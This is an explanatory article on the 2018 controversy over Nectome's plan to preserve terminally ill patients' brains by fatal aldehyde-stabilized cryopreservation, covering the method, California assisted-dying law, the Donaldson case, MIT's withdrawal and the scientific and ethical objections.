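# The 2018 controversy over Nectome's "100 percent fatal" brain preservation plan

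## What did Nectome propose, and what did the March 2018 article report?

Nectome is an American startup whose founders want to preserve human brains in enough detail that people in the future could recover the memories in them. The 2018 and 2019 sources name one of its two founders, Aurelia Song, as Robert McIntyre. On 13 March 2018, Antonio Regalado reported in MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”* that the company planned to embalm the brains of terminally ill people while they were still alive, under general anesthesia. Song told Regalado that the product was "100 percent fatal" and that this set Nectome apart from the other startups backed by its investor Y Combinator.

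Dozens of outlets ran their own versions of the story within days. Three weeks later, MIT had ended a research contract with the company, as Korosec reported in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (2018). The founders then told Live Science that they did not plan to attempt the procedure any time soon.

Much of the coverage was unclear about how far Nectome had got. By March 2018 its team had preserved one human brain, from a dead woman. It had never treated a living person and had no service for sale. Nectome planned to embalm living patients and hoped their minds could later be recovered, which would require technology that nobody had.

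### How the method works

Song's method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC), combines two older techniques. Neuroscientists can fix brain tissue in place almost at once with chemicals called aldehydes, but they had no way to keep a whole brain intact for a century. Cryonicists, who store bodies in extreme cold in the hope of reviving them, could keep a brain cold indefinitely but damaged it in the process of cooling it. Ice crystals destroy cells, so cryonicists first fill the brain with antifreeze chemicals. At a high enough concentration, these let the tissue vitrify, or cool into a glass-like solid without forming ice.

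The antifreeze also does harm, because it draws water out of the tissue. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit that promotes research on long-term brain storage, says in *21st Century Medicine’s Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* that the brain shrinks to half its size and the squeezed branches of its neurons become virtually impossible to follow under an electron microscope. To avoid this, Song fixed the tissue before adding the antifreeze.

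1. The operator opens the carotid arteries in the neck and pumps in glutaraldehyde, an aldehyde that also serves as an embalming fluid, in place of the blood. Pumping fluid through the blood vessels in this way, so that it reaches the whole brain, is called perfusion.
2. The glutaraldehyde forms chemical links between proteins and anchors them to the scaffolding inside each cell. This is fixation. Within a few minutes almost all decay stops, and after an hour the brain could sit at room temperature for days without significant change.
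3. The operator slowly adds ethylene glycol, a common antifreeze, along with chemicals that keep the brain from shrinking. Fixed tissue does not decay in the meantime, so there is no need to hurry.
4. The operator cools the brain to about -135°C, at which point it is a solid glass.

The second step is fatal because linked proteins can no longer do their work in the cell, and the links are irreversible. The foundation's *Large Mammal BPF Prize Winning Announcement* (2018) called the result "a very, very dead brain". Some reporters missed this. Live Science's *You Should Be Very Skeptical of Nectome's Deadly 'Mind-Uploading Service'* opened with a promise that the preserved tissue might come back to life, which is the hope of cryonics but is impossible with ASC. ASC might instead save information, above all the connectome, the complete map of connections between a brain's neurons. Supporters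 hope that someone will eventually scan that map and use it to re-create the person's mind in a computer, which is known as mind uploading.

The method also needs a fresh brain. The chemicals can reach the tissue only through its blood vessels, and the smallest vessels begin to swell and clog within minutes after the heart stops. The chemicals then never reach some regions, where cells keep breaking down. In the animal work that Song became known for, the animal was alive when the pumping began. Kenneth Hayworth, the neuroscientist who heads the foundation, watched the procedure in September 2015 and describes in *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* how glutaraldehyde was pumped into the carotid arteries of a live rabbit. Nectome likewise planned to start the pumping while its dying patients were still alive.

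### Two prizes and a startup

Song came to the problem from artificial intelligence, which she studied at MIT. Begley (2019), in *After ghoulish allegations, a brain-preservation company seeks redemption*, traced the idea to a walk Song took with her father, who asked what she would do if she could not work on AI. Song read about the slow progress of cryobiology and concluded that reviving a frozen brain was hopeless for now but that keeping its information was "1,000 times easier". The engineer Eric Drexler had discussed the same combination of fixation and cold in his 1980s book *Engines of Creation*. According to the foundation, nobody had seriously tested it on a whole mammalian brain.

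The foundation was offering prize money for that. In 2010 the entrepreneur Saar Wilf had pledged $100,000 for a method that could keep every connection in a mammal's brain intact for more than a century. In early 2014 Song wrote to one of the contestants, 21st Century Medicine, a California company that freezes organs for transplant, and said she knew how to win. She volunteered there for two years alongside the cryobiologist Greg Fahy. She told Begley that she spent five months trying some 80 fixatives before glutaraldehyde worked. Song (2026), in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, recalled that the hardest part was getting antifreeze past the blood-brain barrier, the tight lining of the brain's vessels. She adapted the finished rabbit procedure to pigs in one day.

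Song and Fahy published the method in the journal *Cryobiology* in 2015. In February 2016 the foundation awarded them its $26,735 small-mammal prize for a rabbit brain, as it announced in *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize*. Shawn Mikula of the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology, who had embedded a mouse brain in plastic, lost narrowly because Hayworth found damage in the mouse brain's core. The $80,000 large-mammal prize, for a pig brain, followed on 13 March 2018, the day Regalado's article appeared.

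Regalado wrote that the pig's brain was so well preserved that an electron microscope could show every synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. The judges had imaged only small samples. Hayworth saw the brain come out of storage as a solid and watched the technicians warm it and cut it up. According to the foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*, he then took detailed three-dimensional images at one pseudo-randomly chosen spot in each of four slices. Each imaged volume was less than a twentieth of a millimetre across. The tissue looked traceable, meaning that a researcher could follow each connection from neuron to neuron, and further images from other regions looked similar. The most significant flaw was abnormal clumps of fat molecules inside cells, which did not seem to interfere with tracing. Inferring the condition of the whole brain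 from these samples is fair, since nobody could image an entire pig brain, but the claim about every synapse is stronger than that inference supports.

The prize was not an endorsement of Nectome's business either. In the same announcement, the Brain Preservation Foundation declined to support offering ASC to human patients, saying that a single laboratory success could not provide the quality control a human procedure needs. Biopolitical Times' *What if we told you we could back up your mind?* quoted a press release in which 21st Century Medicine denied being a cryonics firm and declined to endorse any form of cryonics.

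Song had left by then. She founded Nectome in 2015 with Michael McCanna, a former MIT roommate, to develop ASC further. In early 2018 the company was in the three-month program at Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley accelerator that gives each startup $120,000 and a chance to pitch to investors. Including that money, Nectome had raised $1 million.

It also had a federal research grant, but reports differ on the amount. Regalado gave $960,000, Quartz more than $915,000 and Begley $870,209. A database copy of the award, Inknowvation's *Whole Brain Nanoscale Preservation/Imaging*, lists payments from the National Institute of Mental Health of $413,765 for 2016 and $502,070 for 2017. The total, $915,835, is consistent only with Quartz's figure.

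Nectome proposed to use the grant to improve two existing ways of preparing brain tissue for microscopy. Both relied on chemicals soaking in from the surface, which limited samples to a thickness of 150 micrometres. Nectome wanted to pump the chemicals through the blood vessels instead so that researchers could prepare whole brains. About a third of the money went to the MIT laboratory of the neuroscientist Edward Boyden, who had helped to invent one of the two techniques. Regalado quoted the company as foreseeing a "commercial opportunity in offering brain preservation". In the full sentence, that opportunity is a service for processing whole brains and a kit for researchers to use in their own laboratories, and the project summary contains nothing about dying patients.

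### The trial in Portland

Nectome's one human case took place a few weeks before the article. In January 2018 Song, McCanna and a pathologist they had hired moved into an Airbnb in Portland, Oregon, and waited several weeks for the chance to buy a freshly dead body. In February Aeternitas, a company that arranges body donations to science, supplied the body of an elderly woman. The company's founder confirmed this to Regalado but would not disclose her age, the cause of death or the price.

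The team began work in a mortuary 2.5 hours after her death, and the procedure took about six hours. It was the first use of ASC on a human brain. Song called the brain "one of the best-preserved ever" but acknowledged that even this short delay had damaged it. The team was cutting the brain into thin sheets to examine under an electron microscope, rather than storing it.

That examination evidently went badly. Song wrote in 2026 that no human brain she preserved after any appreciable delay was traceable, including one she reached only 90 minutes after death. The work in Portland therefore showed that a small team could carry out the procedure on a human body outside a laboratory, but not that the procedure preserved a human connectome. The failure fits the company's claim that the brain has to be fresh.

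### The plan for living patients

Song described the Portland case to Regalado as a trial run for a future service that would begin while the patient was still alive. A team would put a terminally ill patient under general anesthesia, connect the patient to a heart-lung machine, and pump preserving chemicals into the carotid arteries, which would kill the patient. Because the machine would keep fluid flowing while the chemicals replaced the blood, the damage seen in the Portland case would not have time to begin.

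"The user experience will be identical to physician-assisted suicide," Song told Regalado. That may be roughly true for the patient, who would lose consciousness, but not for the people in the room, because a surgical team would be operating on someone alive. In assisted dying, a terminally ill person takes a prescribed lethal drug. The company had consulted lawyers and believed its service would be legal under California's End of Life Option Act, which has permitted assisted dying under set conditions since June 2016.

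Like Regalado, the Brain Preservation Foundation said in *BPF Video Series Episode 1 of 8* that Nectome planned to offer the procedure under assisted dying laws. The foundation, whose president knew Song's work first-hand, also urged Nectome to involve medical ethicists, physicians and lawyers.

Regalado wrote that the storage service was not for sale and might not be for several years. But Song said that the company wanted to try the method "in the near future" on someone with a terminal illness who was already planning an assisted death.

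### The waiting list and the slogans

Nectome had nothing to sell, so it tested demand with a waiting list. A place cost $10,000, refundable to anyone who changed their mind. By March 2018, 25 people had paid, consistent with the "more than $200,000" in deposits that Korosec reported. One of them was Sam Altman, then 32 and a leading figure at Y Combinator. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," he told Regalado. The next day Donnelly (2018), in *Nectome Wants to Preserve Your Brain for Decades*, called the 25 "paying customers" and wrote that for $10,000 Nectome "will embalm your brain". Both descriptions are wrong, because the money paid only for a place on the waiting list.

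How much people knew when they paid is harder to establish. Nectome asked on its home page, "What if we told you we could back up your mind?" On its waiting list page, it invited "early adopters" to help fund research in return for first access to any later services. According to Biopolitical Times, Nectome did not mention on that page or the form behind it that customers would have to die in the process. Only after people signed up did they get a message explaining that "it does involve a heart bypass surgery", because Nectome used the blood vessels to deliver its chemicals throughout the body. Nectome had not set a price, but Biopolitical Times guessed that the operation alone would cost $100,000, with storage extra.

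The founders knew that they were claiming more than their results supported. While rehearsing a two-minute pitch for Y Combinator's investors, they changed the company slogan from "We archive your mind" to "Committed to the goal of archiving your mind". They were also inclined to leave out a picture of the Portland woman's brain, which some people had found unpleasant. Song told Regalado that "product-market fit is people believing that it works".

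They would have to believe far more than the pig brain had shown. Regalado noted that a single nerve can connect to 8,000 others. Hayworth, who thinks that a connectome could be enough to re-create a person's consciousness, told him that reading such a map from a human brain might be possible in 100 years. In 2018, mapping even a square millimetre of mouse brain was an overwhelming job, and nobody had yet found a memory in dead tissue. Song claimed only that a simulation was "close enough that it's worth something", not that it would be the same person. She argued that each generation's wisdom dies with it because there is no way to store it.

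## Would the plan have been legal under California law?

The plan would almost certainly have been illegal. The End of Life Option Act allows a dying person to take a lethal drug but does not allow anyone else to kill that person. Under the plan Song described in 2018, a surgical team would have killed the patient. No court ruled on the plan, because Nectome never tried it, but a California appeal court had turned down a similar request in 1992.

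### What the Act permits

California's governor signed the Act on 5 October 2015, and it took effect on 9 June 2016, according to the Physician Assistant Board's *California End of Life Option Act*. The California Legislature's *End of Life Option Act* (2015) covers only adult California residents who can still make medical decisions and have an incurable disease that doctors expect to cause death within six months. The attending physician, who is in charge of the patient's care, makes the diagnosis, and an independent doctor must confirm it. If there are signs of a mental disorder, a psychiatrist or psychologist must assess the patient before anyone can prescribe the drug.

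In March 2018 the patient also had to request the drug three times: twice orally, at least 15 days apart, and once in writing. The attending physician had to receive all three requests directly. Two adult witnesses had to watch the patient sign the written request and attest that the patient was of sound mind and under no pressure. Only one witness could be a relative or an heir, and neither could be one of the doctors assessing the patient. Nobody could make a request on the patient's behalf, even with a power of attorney. The attending physician had to talk to the patient alone about possible coercion. In the 48 hours before taking the drug, the patient had to sign a final form acknowledging that they were free not to take it.

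Once the paperwork is complete, the patient must "self-administer" the drug. The Act defines this as an "affirmative, conscious, and physical act of administering and ingesting" it. Other people may be present and may prepare the drug, but the Act does not protect them from prosecution if they help the patient ingest it. Under section 443.18, nothing in the Act authorizes a doctor or anyone else to end a person's life "by lethal injection, mercy killing, or active euthanasia". Under the same section, actions that comply with the Act do not count as suicide, assisted suicide or homicide.

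Legislators have since amended the Act, including by extending it from 2026 to 2031, as a later version of section 443.18 of the California Health and Safety Code shows. But in 2025 patients still had to ingest the drug themselves, according to *California's End of Life Option Act*, Nolo's legal guide for the public.

### The plan against the rules

Nectome's patients could have met the conditions for a prescription, because Song was talking about terminally ill people who were already planning an assisted death. The legal difficulty is with what would have happened after the prescription.

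In an assisted death, the patient self-administers the drug. Under Nectome's plan, the surgical team would have done everything while the patient was unconscious.

The cause of death would not have met the Act's requirements either. The Act defines an "aid-in-dying drug" as one that a physician prescribes and the patient can choose to take. Replacing a patient's blood with glutaraldehyde is very different. Pumping a deadly chemical into someone's arteries is hard to distinguish from lethal injection, and even if a lawyer could distinguish them, the procedure would still be active euthanasia.

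Legislators also required the patient's act to be conscious, which protects the patient's right to back out. A patient holding a cup of the drug can still put it down, but a patient under anesthesia can no longer back out, even before the surgeons reach the lethal step. Letting the patient switch on the pumps before the anesthetic took effect might not have solved the problem, because the patient has to ingest the drug as well as administer it.

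Nectome's contracts might also have caused legal problems. Under section 443.12, a contractual obligation may not depend on whether a patient requests the drug or withdraws the request. A company that sold preservation on the understanding that the customer would go through with an assisted death would have had to word its agreements carefully. It is also a felony to exert undue influence on someone to request the drug, a potential legal risk for a business whose service begins with the customer's death.

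Without the Act's protection, the surgical team would have been subject to ordinary homicide law, although doing something the Act does not authorize is not automatically a crime.

### The best case for Nectome

Nectome had legal advice, but Regalado did not name the lawyers or explain their reasoning in MIT Technology Review, and Nectome does not appear to have published that reasoning since. Any account of their argument is therefore a reconstruction.

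In the most promising version of the plan, the patient first completes every step in the Act and swallows the prescribed drug unaided. The team then starts the perfusion once the patient is unconscious, but while the heart is still beating. By that point the patient has performed the conscious act that legislators required and has taken a dose meant to be fatal. The surgeons could argue that they are only carrying out a procedure the patient agreed to, on someone who is already dying by lawful means. Nothing in the Act expressly forbids surgery in that interval.

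This would satisfy the requirement for a conscious act, but the surgeons would still kill the patient. California law defines death as the irreversible end of either circulation and breathing or all brain function. A patient whose heart is beating on its own meets neither criterion, so the perfusion would kill the patient before the drug did. The Act protects people who watch or who prepare the drug, but not people who cause the death by other means.

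The surgeons also could not claim that they would shorten a patient's life by only seconds. Max Harms, an AI researcher who visited the company, notes in *Nectome* (2026) that it sometimes takes hours after a patient swallows the drugs for anyone to declare legal death.

Some researchers regard the law on starting preservation before death as unclear. In October 2025, a team led by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston of Monash University surveyed 334 American physicians, according to Epocrates, a medical information service. The team argued that doctors' openness, together with this legal ambiguity, was a reason to develop clearer rules for patients who ask for preservation. This argument for a new law gives little support to the belief that the 2015 Act already covered the procedure.

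### Donaldson v. Van de Kamp

California judges had considered a plan like Nectome's a generation earlier. In 1988, doctors diagnosed Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician and software scientist, with an inoperable brain tumor. They expected it to leave him in a vegetative state and then kill him by August 1993, so he wanted the cryonics organization Alcor to freeze him while his brain was still worth saving. In *The Donaldson Case*, his lawyers, Ashwoth and Epstein, told the appeal court that freezing him would be "fruitless" if he had to wait for a natural death.

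In *The Thomas Donaldson Case*, Donaldson recalled that he sued on 1 May 1990 under both the federal and the California constitutions. He asked the courts to declare that he had a right to be frozen before death with other people's help. He and Carlos Mondragon, who planned to assist him, also sought an order against prosecuting the helpers and another to keep the coroner away from Donaldson's body, since an autopsy could ruin his chance of revival. As a fallback, Donaldson proposed to take a lethal dose of drugs, with Mondragon's advice and encouragement, so that the freezing could begin as soon as possible after his legal death.

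Reason's *Cold Comfort* quoted a deputy attorney general's view of the main plan: "That's murder one, baby." The trial judge, Ronald Stevens, refused to allow it because he thought that would take "a giant step" beyond existing case law. Donaldson appealed, and on 29 January 1992 three judges of the California Court of Appeal unanimously ruled against him. Lawyers cite the case as both *Donaldson v. Van de Kamp* and *Donaldson v. Lungren*, named after two successive attorneys general.

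Donaldson had compared himself to patients who refuse life support, which courts already allowed even when the patient would die as a result. He argued that a doctor who disconnects a machine causes a death as surely as one who acts in some other way. Justice Gilbert (1992), in *Donaldson v. Lungren*, conceded that the cases looked similar. But he wrote that life support postpones a death that is already coming, and stopping it allows that death to happen. Donaldson had no such treatment to stop, and instead "a third person will simply kill Donaldson".

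Suicide was not a crime, and Gilbert found Donaldson's interest in ending his own life more compelling than the state's abstract interest in preserving life. But he held that anyone who helped Donaldson could not be immune from prosecution. The state needed to be able to investigate, because it is difficult and perhaps impossible to judge a helper's motives or rule out undue influence. Donaldson objected that a disabled voter may have help getting to the polls. Gilbert answered that the state wants people to vote, but has good reason to stop people from influencing others to kill themselves.

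The judges also rejected Mondragon's claim that free speech protected his advice, because he planned to take a direct part in the death. They refused to order the coroner to ignore a legal duty to investigate. Gilbert accepted that a court could conceivably design a procedure for supervising such a death, but he considered the problem "a legislative matter rather than a judicial one".

Legislators took up the issue 23 years later and legalized something close to Donaldson's fallback request. A qualified patient may now take a lethal drug with other people present. Even this option might have come too late for Donaldson, because he would have needed to be within six months of death and still able to make his own decisions. His main request, that somebody else end his life at the best moment for preservation, remained illegal. Nectome proposed essentially the same thing in 2018.

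The ruling is limited as a precedent because the judges decided what the constitution guaranteed and did not interpret the Act, which did not yet exist. But Midpage's *Donorovich-O'Donnell v. Harris*, a summary of a later California case on the ban on assisting suicide, lists it among the authorities. Pommer (1993), in *Donaldson v. Van de Kamp*, thought that courts could allow freezing before death in some circumstances if they weighed the interests as they had in the life-support cases, though he too expected legislation to be more effective.

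Nectome would have been in a weaker position than Donaldson in at least one way. *Premortem Cryopreservation Does Not Cause Death* (2017) questions why the judges treated his case as one about assisted suicide, when he wanted to be frozen so that he could be revived once there was a cure. The objection has some merit, although Donaldson's own complaint conceded that he would be legally dead. Nectome could not have made the same objection, because fixation rules out biological revival.

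A homicide investigation could also have ruined the preservation. California coroners must investigate suspected homicides and may take custody of the body, and the brain Nectome had just preserved would have been evidence.

### Before and after legal death

California judges were far more willing to allow cryonics once the patient was dead. Pommer describes *Mitchell v. Roe*, another 1992 appeal, which began when the state health department refused to issue death certificates and permits for people who had donated their bodies to Alcor. The judges upheld an order barring the department from interfering, because there was no evidence that Alcor endangered public health. The department had also asked what would happen to a dead person's estate if Alcor revived that person. The judges were confident that future officials would be "far wiser than we" and could work it out.

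The legality of brain preservation depends largely on when it starts. Pumping glutaraldehyde into a living patient kills them, and whoever does it risks a murder charge even if the patient agreed. The same procedure an hour after a doctor has declared death is the embalming of a donated body. That delay is a problem for Nectome because an hour is long enough for the brain's small blood vessels to clog.

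Nectome now accepts that the law rules out its original plan. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Song wrote in March 2026 that ASC "must be done pre-mortem" and that end-of-life laws worldwide "don't allow ASC as an option". She did not mention the lawyers the company had consulted before the 2018 article. A non-lawyer answering questions for Nectome explained in a comment that you cannot connect people to a heart bypass and give them drugs to stop their hearts, even if they are terminally ill and consent. The commenter could imagine a legal exception for preservation but knew of nobody who had seriously considered making one.

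These statements deserve some weight, because the company would have had an easier time if the law were otherwise, but they are not legal opinions. Harms says the company also has legal consultants in Oregon, California and Washington, D.C. He hopes Oregon will change its law to let doctors inject the drugs, as Canada does, and ideally to allow a machine to keep the patient's blood circulating while someone pronounces death.

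Song had considered trying to get ASC written into end-of-life laws, but decided instead to find a method that works after death. She announced it in the March 2026 post *Less Dead*, where she told prospective customers that "preservation occurs after legal death".

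## What were the scientific and ethical objections, and how were they answered?

Neuroscientists mostly attacked the idea that a preserved brain would still hold its owner's memories. This objection, like the complaint that companies such as Nectome sell false hope, applies to any form of brain preservation, even one that starts hours after a natural death. The charge that Nectome might entice people to die applies only to procedures that kill the patient and, to a lesser extent, to those that work better if the patient arranges when to die.

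### Is a connectome enough?

In the days after Regalado's article, Live Science asked several neuroscientists about the plan, and all of them thought it was ridiculous. Sam Gershman, a computational neuroscientist at Harvard, agreed that memory depends on the connectome, because a brain without connections would remember nothing. But when he considered whether the connections alone would be enough to reconstruct someone's memories, his answer was "almost certainly no". He listed what else a scientist would need to know:

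- the strength of each synapse, and whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron
- various time constants, which describe how quickly cells and synapses respond
- which neuromodulators are present (chemicals that adjust how groups of neurons behave)
- the changing state of the dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on a neuron where many synapses sit

Gershman added that even this list rests on the assumption that synapses store memories. Jens Foell of Florida State University made the related point that processes inside a neuron help determine when it fires. These processes depend on proteins much smaller than a synapse, some of which are short-lived.

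Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University, had made a similar case against cryonics in 2015. He studies *C. elegans*, a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Biologists had known its complete wiring for 30 years but still could not simulate its nervous system. Hayworth replied in *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article* (2015) that the worm was hard to simulate because researchers knew too little about how its types of neuron work. They could learn that from other worms, he argued, and use it to interpret the wiring of one particular worm. He also pointed out that electron microscope images reveal much about a synapse's strength, and that textbooks already describe which kinds of neuron in the visual cortex excite their neighbors.

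This answers the first item on Gershman's list fairly well, but Hendricks had a counterexample. When worms learn to avoid a taste, a particular form of insulin receptor moves to certain synapses. As far as he remembered, nobody had shown that the cells' shape or wiring changed. An electron microscope might miss such a memory. Song suggested that Hendricks used "connectome" to mean a diagram of which neurons connect, while Hayworth used it to mean everything that an expert could infer from detailed images.

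The tissue may also contain more than a microscope can show. Fixation should hold in place a receptor that has moved to a synapse, even if the receptor is invisible in a wiring map. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, expect ASC to hold proteins, fats and genetic material in place throughout the brain, although it stops all activity and lets the electrical and chemical gradients across cells dissipate. Gershman's objection is therefore strong against the hope of recovering memories from a wiring map alone, but weaker against the claim that the memories are still somewhere in the tissue.

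Some evidence also suggests that long-term memories do not depend on anything as short-lived as Foell's proteins. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and McKenzie and colleagues report in a 2024 review, *Structural brain preservation*, that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. In animals, blocking the production of new proteins around the time of training disrupts a memory, but Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report that doing so six or more days later has no effect on recall. Old memories must therefore be stored in something fairly stable. These findings don't show that the stable part survives embalming, because nobody had embalmed the brains involved.

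Nectome's most prominent defender was Sebastian Seung, a connectome expert at Princeton. Live Science reported his argument that the method was unlikely to save enough to revive memories, but that his colleagues could not know for certain it would fail. In an email quoted in its article *MIT Just Cut Ties with Nectome, the '100-Percent-Fatal' Brain-Preserving Company* (2018), he called the Nectome route "far-fetched" but thought that someone could rationally prefer it to ordinary death, or to cryonics, which had never been shown to preserve a connectome. Seung was not involved in the company, but he had served on the panel that awarded the pig brain prize, and Nectome had put his TED talk on its website. His argument may justify a dying person's gamble on the method, but it gives little reason to expect the method to work.

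A later survey suggests that neuroscientists are more divided than the 2018 coverage implied. In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 of them about a hypothetical animal brain preserved perfectly with ASC. The median estimate was a 41% chance that the brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few people may hold a view near the median. The median was 30% among researchers who specialize in how the brain stores memories and 50% among the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

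The survey has weaknesses. At most 12% of the people invited in either group responded, and one of its authors, Kendziorra, works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes preservation. Respondents also gave opinions about a perfect procedure, so their answers don't show how well Nectome could treat a real patient. Direct evidence is still missing. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, published in October 2026, describes the question of whether structure alone preserves memory as "unresolved". It cites an experiment in which roundworms still showed learned behavior after researchers vitrified and revived them. Nobody could revive a worm after fixation, so this experiment does not test ASC.

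### MIT ends its contract

On 2 April 2018 the MIT Media Lab announced that MIT intended to end its subcontract with Nectome. Edward Boyden's group was using its third of the federal grant to try to combine Nectome's chemistry with expansion microscopy, the group's own technique for swelling brain tissue to make it easier to study. The group wanted to see the circuits of mouse brains more clearly, which might help other researchers find drugs for brain disorders. MIT said that Boyden had no personal financial, operational or contractual ties to the company.

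Boyden had told MIT Technology Review that a preservation service "might be a very useful thing", provided companies were "up-front about what we do know and what we don't know".

MIT said it broke with Nectome because of the scientific premises behind the company's commercial plans and "certain public statements" the company had made. It did not say which statements. Gizmodo pointed to a passage in which Nectome said it could become feasible "within the century" to digitize a customer's brain and re-create their mind.

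MIT explained that nobody knows which kinds of molecule have to survive for a memory to survive, so nobody can say whether a given technique preserves enough of them. Some critics had gone further, including Sten Linnarsson of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, who called the company's basic proposition "just false", according to the BBC's *Brain back-up firm Nectome loses link to MIT* (2018). MIT left open the possibility that scientists would one day measure enough molecules across a circuit, simulate them together and reproduce what the brain did. It hoped to contribute to that research, but warned that there was "no guarantee that it is possible at all".

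Seung could have accepted nearly all of this. He and MIT disagreed more about whether so much uncertainty was compatible with a commercial plan than about the science. The 2024 survey supports MIT's point about molecules. Although 70.5% of respondents thought that long-term memory lies mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, they did not agree on which physical features someone would have to read. A majority thought that someone would have to identify and locate at least some individual molecules.

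MIT's other concern was that scientists cannot measure consciousness directly, so even with a perfect simulation of a human brain they would not know what, if anything, the simulation felt. MIT noted that some people consider this problem unsolvable.

Hayworth had answered in 2015 that consciousness is a kind of computation, so a computer running the same computation would also be conscious, and that copying a mind is no more mysterious than moving files to a new laptop. Even if he is right, his theory does not provide a way to check whether a particular simulation is conscious. Asking it would not help much, because an accurate copy of a person would claim to be conscious whether or not it was.

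Hendricks also argued that a simulation could be conscious and have all the customer's memories while the customer remained dead. If someone made an exact replica of him, he wrote, neither he nor the replica would want to be the one who got blown up. Hayworth called this argument a "philosophical trap", but he was asserting a theory of personal identity that many people do not share, and no experiment on preserved tissue could settle the question.

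MIT did not address the ethics of killing patients. NeuroDojo's *Mind uploading company will kill you* (2018) quoted Regalado's remark that MIT's statement did not "cite the specific ethical issue (encouraging suicide)".

### Would the offer entice people to die?

Linnarsson's main objection was ethical. "It is so unethical—I can't describe how unethical it is," he said (UPI, 2018). He thought MIT's involvement gave Nectome credibility and made it more likely that "some people actually kill themselves to donate their brains".

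Even Hayworth was worried, telling MIT Technology Review that Nectome could look as if it was "enticing someone to commit suicide". He said that by asking people to pay for a place on its waiting list, Song was walking "a very fine line" that she "may have already crossed". He wanted the company to publish its protocol in a medical journal before selling anything, so that doctors and ethicists could debate it.

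The Center for Genetics and Society complained that Nectome did not mention death until after people had signed up. Customers could still back out at that point, but a company that recruits people for a fatal procedure should tell them it is fatal before they sign up.

Someone who died by suicide at home in the hope of being preserved would probably be found too late for the brain to be preserved. A terminally ill patient might more plausibly choose to die sooner than they otherwise would, especially if the disease is destroying their brain. Thomas Donaldson asked judges to let him die early for this reason. Andrade and Campo Redondo (2023) note in *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* that he lived until 2006, some 13 years longer than his doctors had predicted. He could have lost more than a decade of life if the judges had agreed.

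The main reply is that refusing to offer preservation could also lead to deaths. In January 2018, two months before the controversy, Hayworth wrote in *Letter of support for Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreservation* that some terminally ill patients would see ASC as their last chance of survival, and that it would be "profoundly unethical and immoral" to withhold it from them. He said he would probably choose it himself.

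But Hayworth wanted researchers to test the whole procedure on animals or donated bodies and publish the results before anyone offered it to patients. Each preserved brain would then need at least a whole-brain scan to find regions the chemicals had missed and an examination of needle samples under an electron microscope. Technicians would have to do both checks after cooling and rewarming the brain, so that any ice damage would be visible, and share the results with the patient's family and the hospital. Patients would have to sign an agreement stating plainly that the procedure pumps a deadly chemical through their blood vessels and that nobody knows how to retrieve the information it is meant to save.

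Hayworth had been even stricter two years earlier. After the rabbit brain won its prize, he argued in *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics* (2016) that a hospital should begin clinical trials only after other laboratories had replicated the result and a medical team had then tested the method on animals under the conditions in which people actually die. A reader objected that such trials made no sense, since a procedure that kills the patient is obviously unsafe and nobody can measure whether it works without reviving someone. Hayworth's proposed trials would indeed measure only how well the brain's structure had survived. That evidence is useful, but patients would still have to judge for themselves whether preserving structure is enough.

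A case in Germany shows what more careful consent might look like. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in her early 50s with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Her doctors let her choose between no brain donation, donation for ordinary research, and long-term preservation. They told her that the consequences of mapping a preserved brain were "currently not foreseeable" and that reading out its memories was speculation. Nectome, by contrast, had advertised the idea of backing up people's minds.

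The woman chose preservation. Six months later, on her own initiative, she told her doctors that she wanted to end her life. The pathologists could not begin until 20 hours after her death. The sample they examined was full of small holes, although some synapses were still visible.

German and colleagues want to reduce such delays without giving patients a reason to die. They propose that independent assessors approve a patient's assisted death first. After a period of reflection, the patient could consent to preservation, and could withdraw from any part of the plan at any time. A surgical team would start only after the patient had died and a short waiting period had passed. This addresses much of Linnarsson's concern, but a patient who knows about preservation from the start may still have it in mind when asking to die. The researchers recognize this risk. They say people who choose preservation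 may miscalculate, whereas organ donors may come under pressure from others.

### Saving a life or ending one

Some ethicists reject the premise that preservation kills. Cerullo (2016), in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation*, uses the information-theoretic definition of death, under which a person dies only when nobody could recover their memory and personality from the brain, even in principle. He argues that the connectome contains this information, so preserving it is a life-saving medical procedure. He also argues that patients have a right to choose such procedures unless doing so would seriously harm society, and he finds no such harm.

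Cerullo's argument supports Nectome less than it first seems to. He assumes that clinical trials have already shown that the method preserves the human connectome, and that the procedure begins minutes or more after brain death. Neither was true of the 2018 plan. He was also writing for the Brain Preservation Foundation and was optimistic about the technology. He cited a European project that aimed to emulate a whole mouse brain within five years, whereas the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 thought the chance of achieving this would not reach 50 percent until about 2065.

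In a 2017 article in *Bioethics*, the philosophers Francesca Minerva and Anders Sandberg defended what they called "cryothanasia", which is euthanasia followed by cryopreservation. They argued that the usual objections to euthanasia should not apply, because even if the patient is never revived "the intention is clearly to extend life", as BioEdge quoted them.

Andrade and Campo Redondo reach a similar conclusion through the doctrine of double effect, which can permit a harmful act if the person does not intend the harm. They argue that under the information-theoretic definition of death, Donaldson was not really asking anyone to kill him. They concede that this definition is "somewhat fringe" and that few people outside cryonics defend it.

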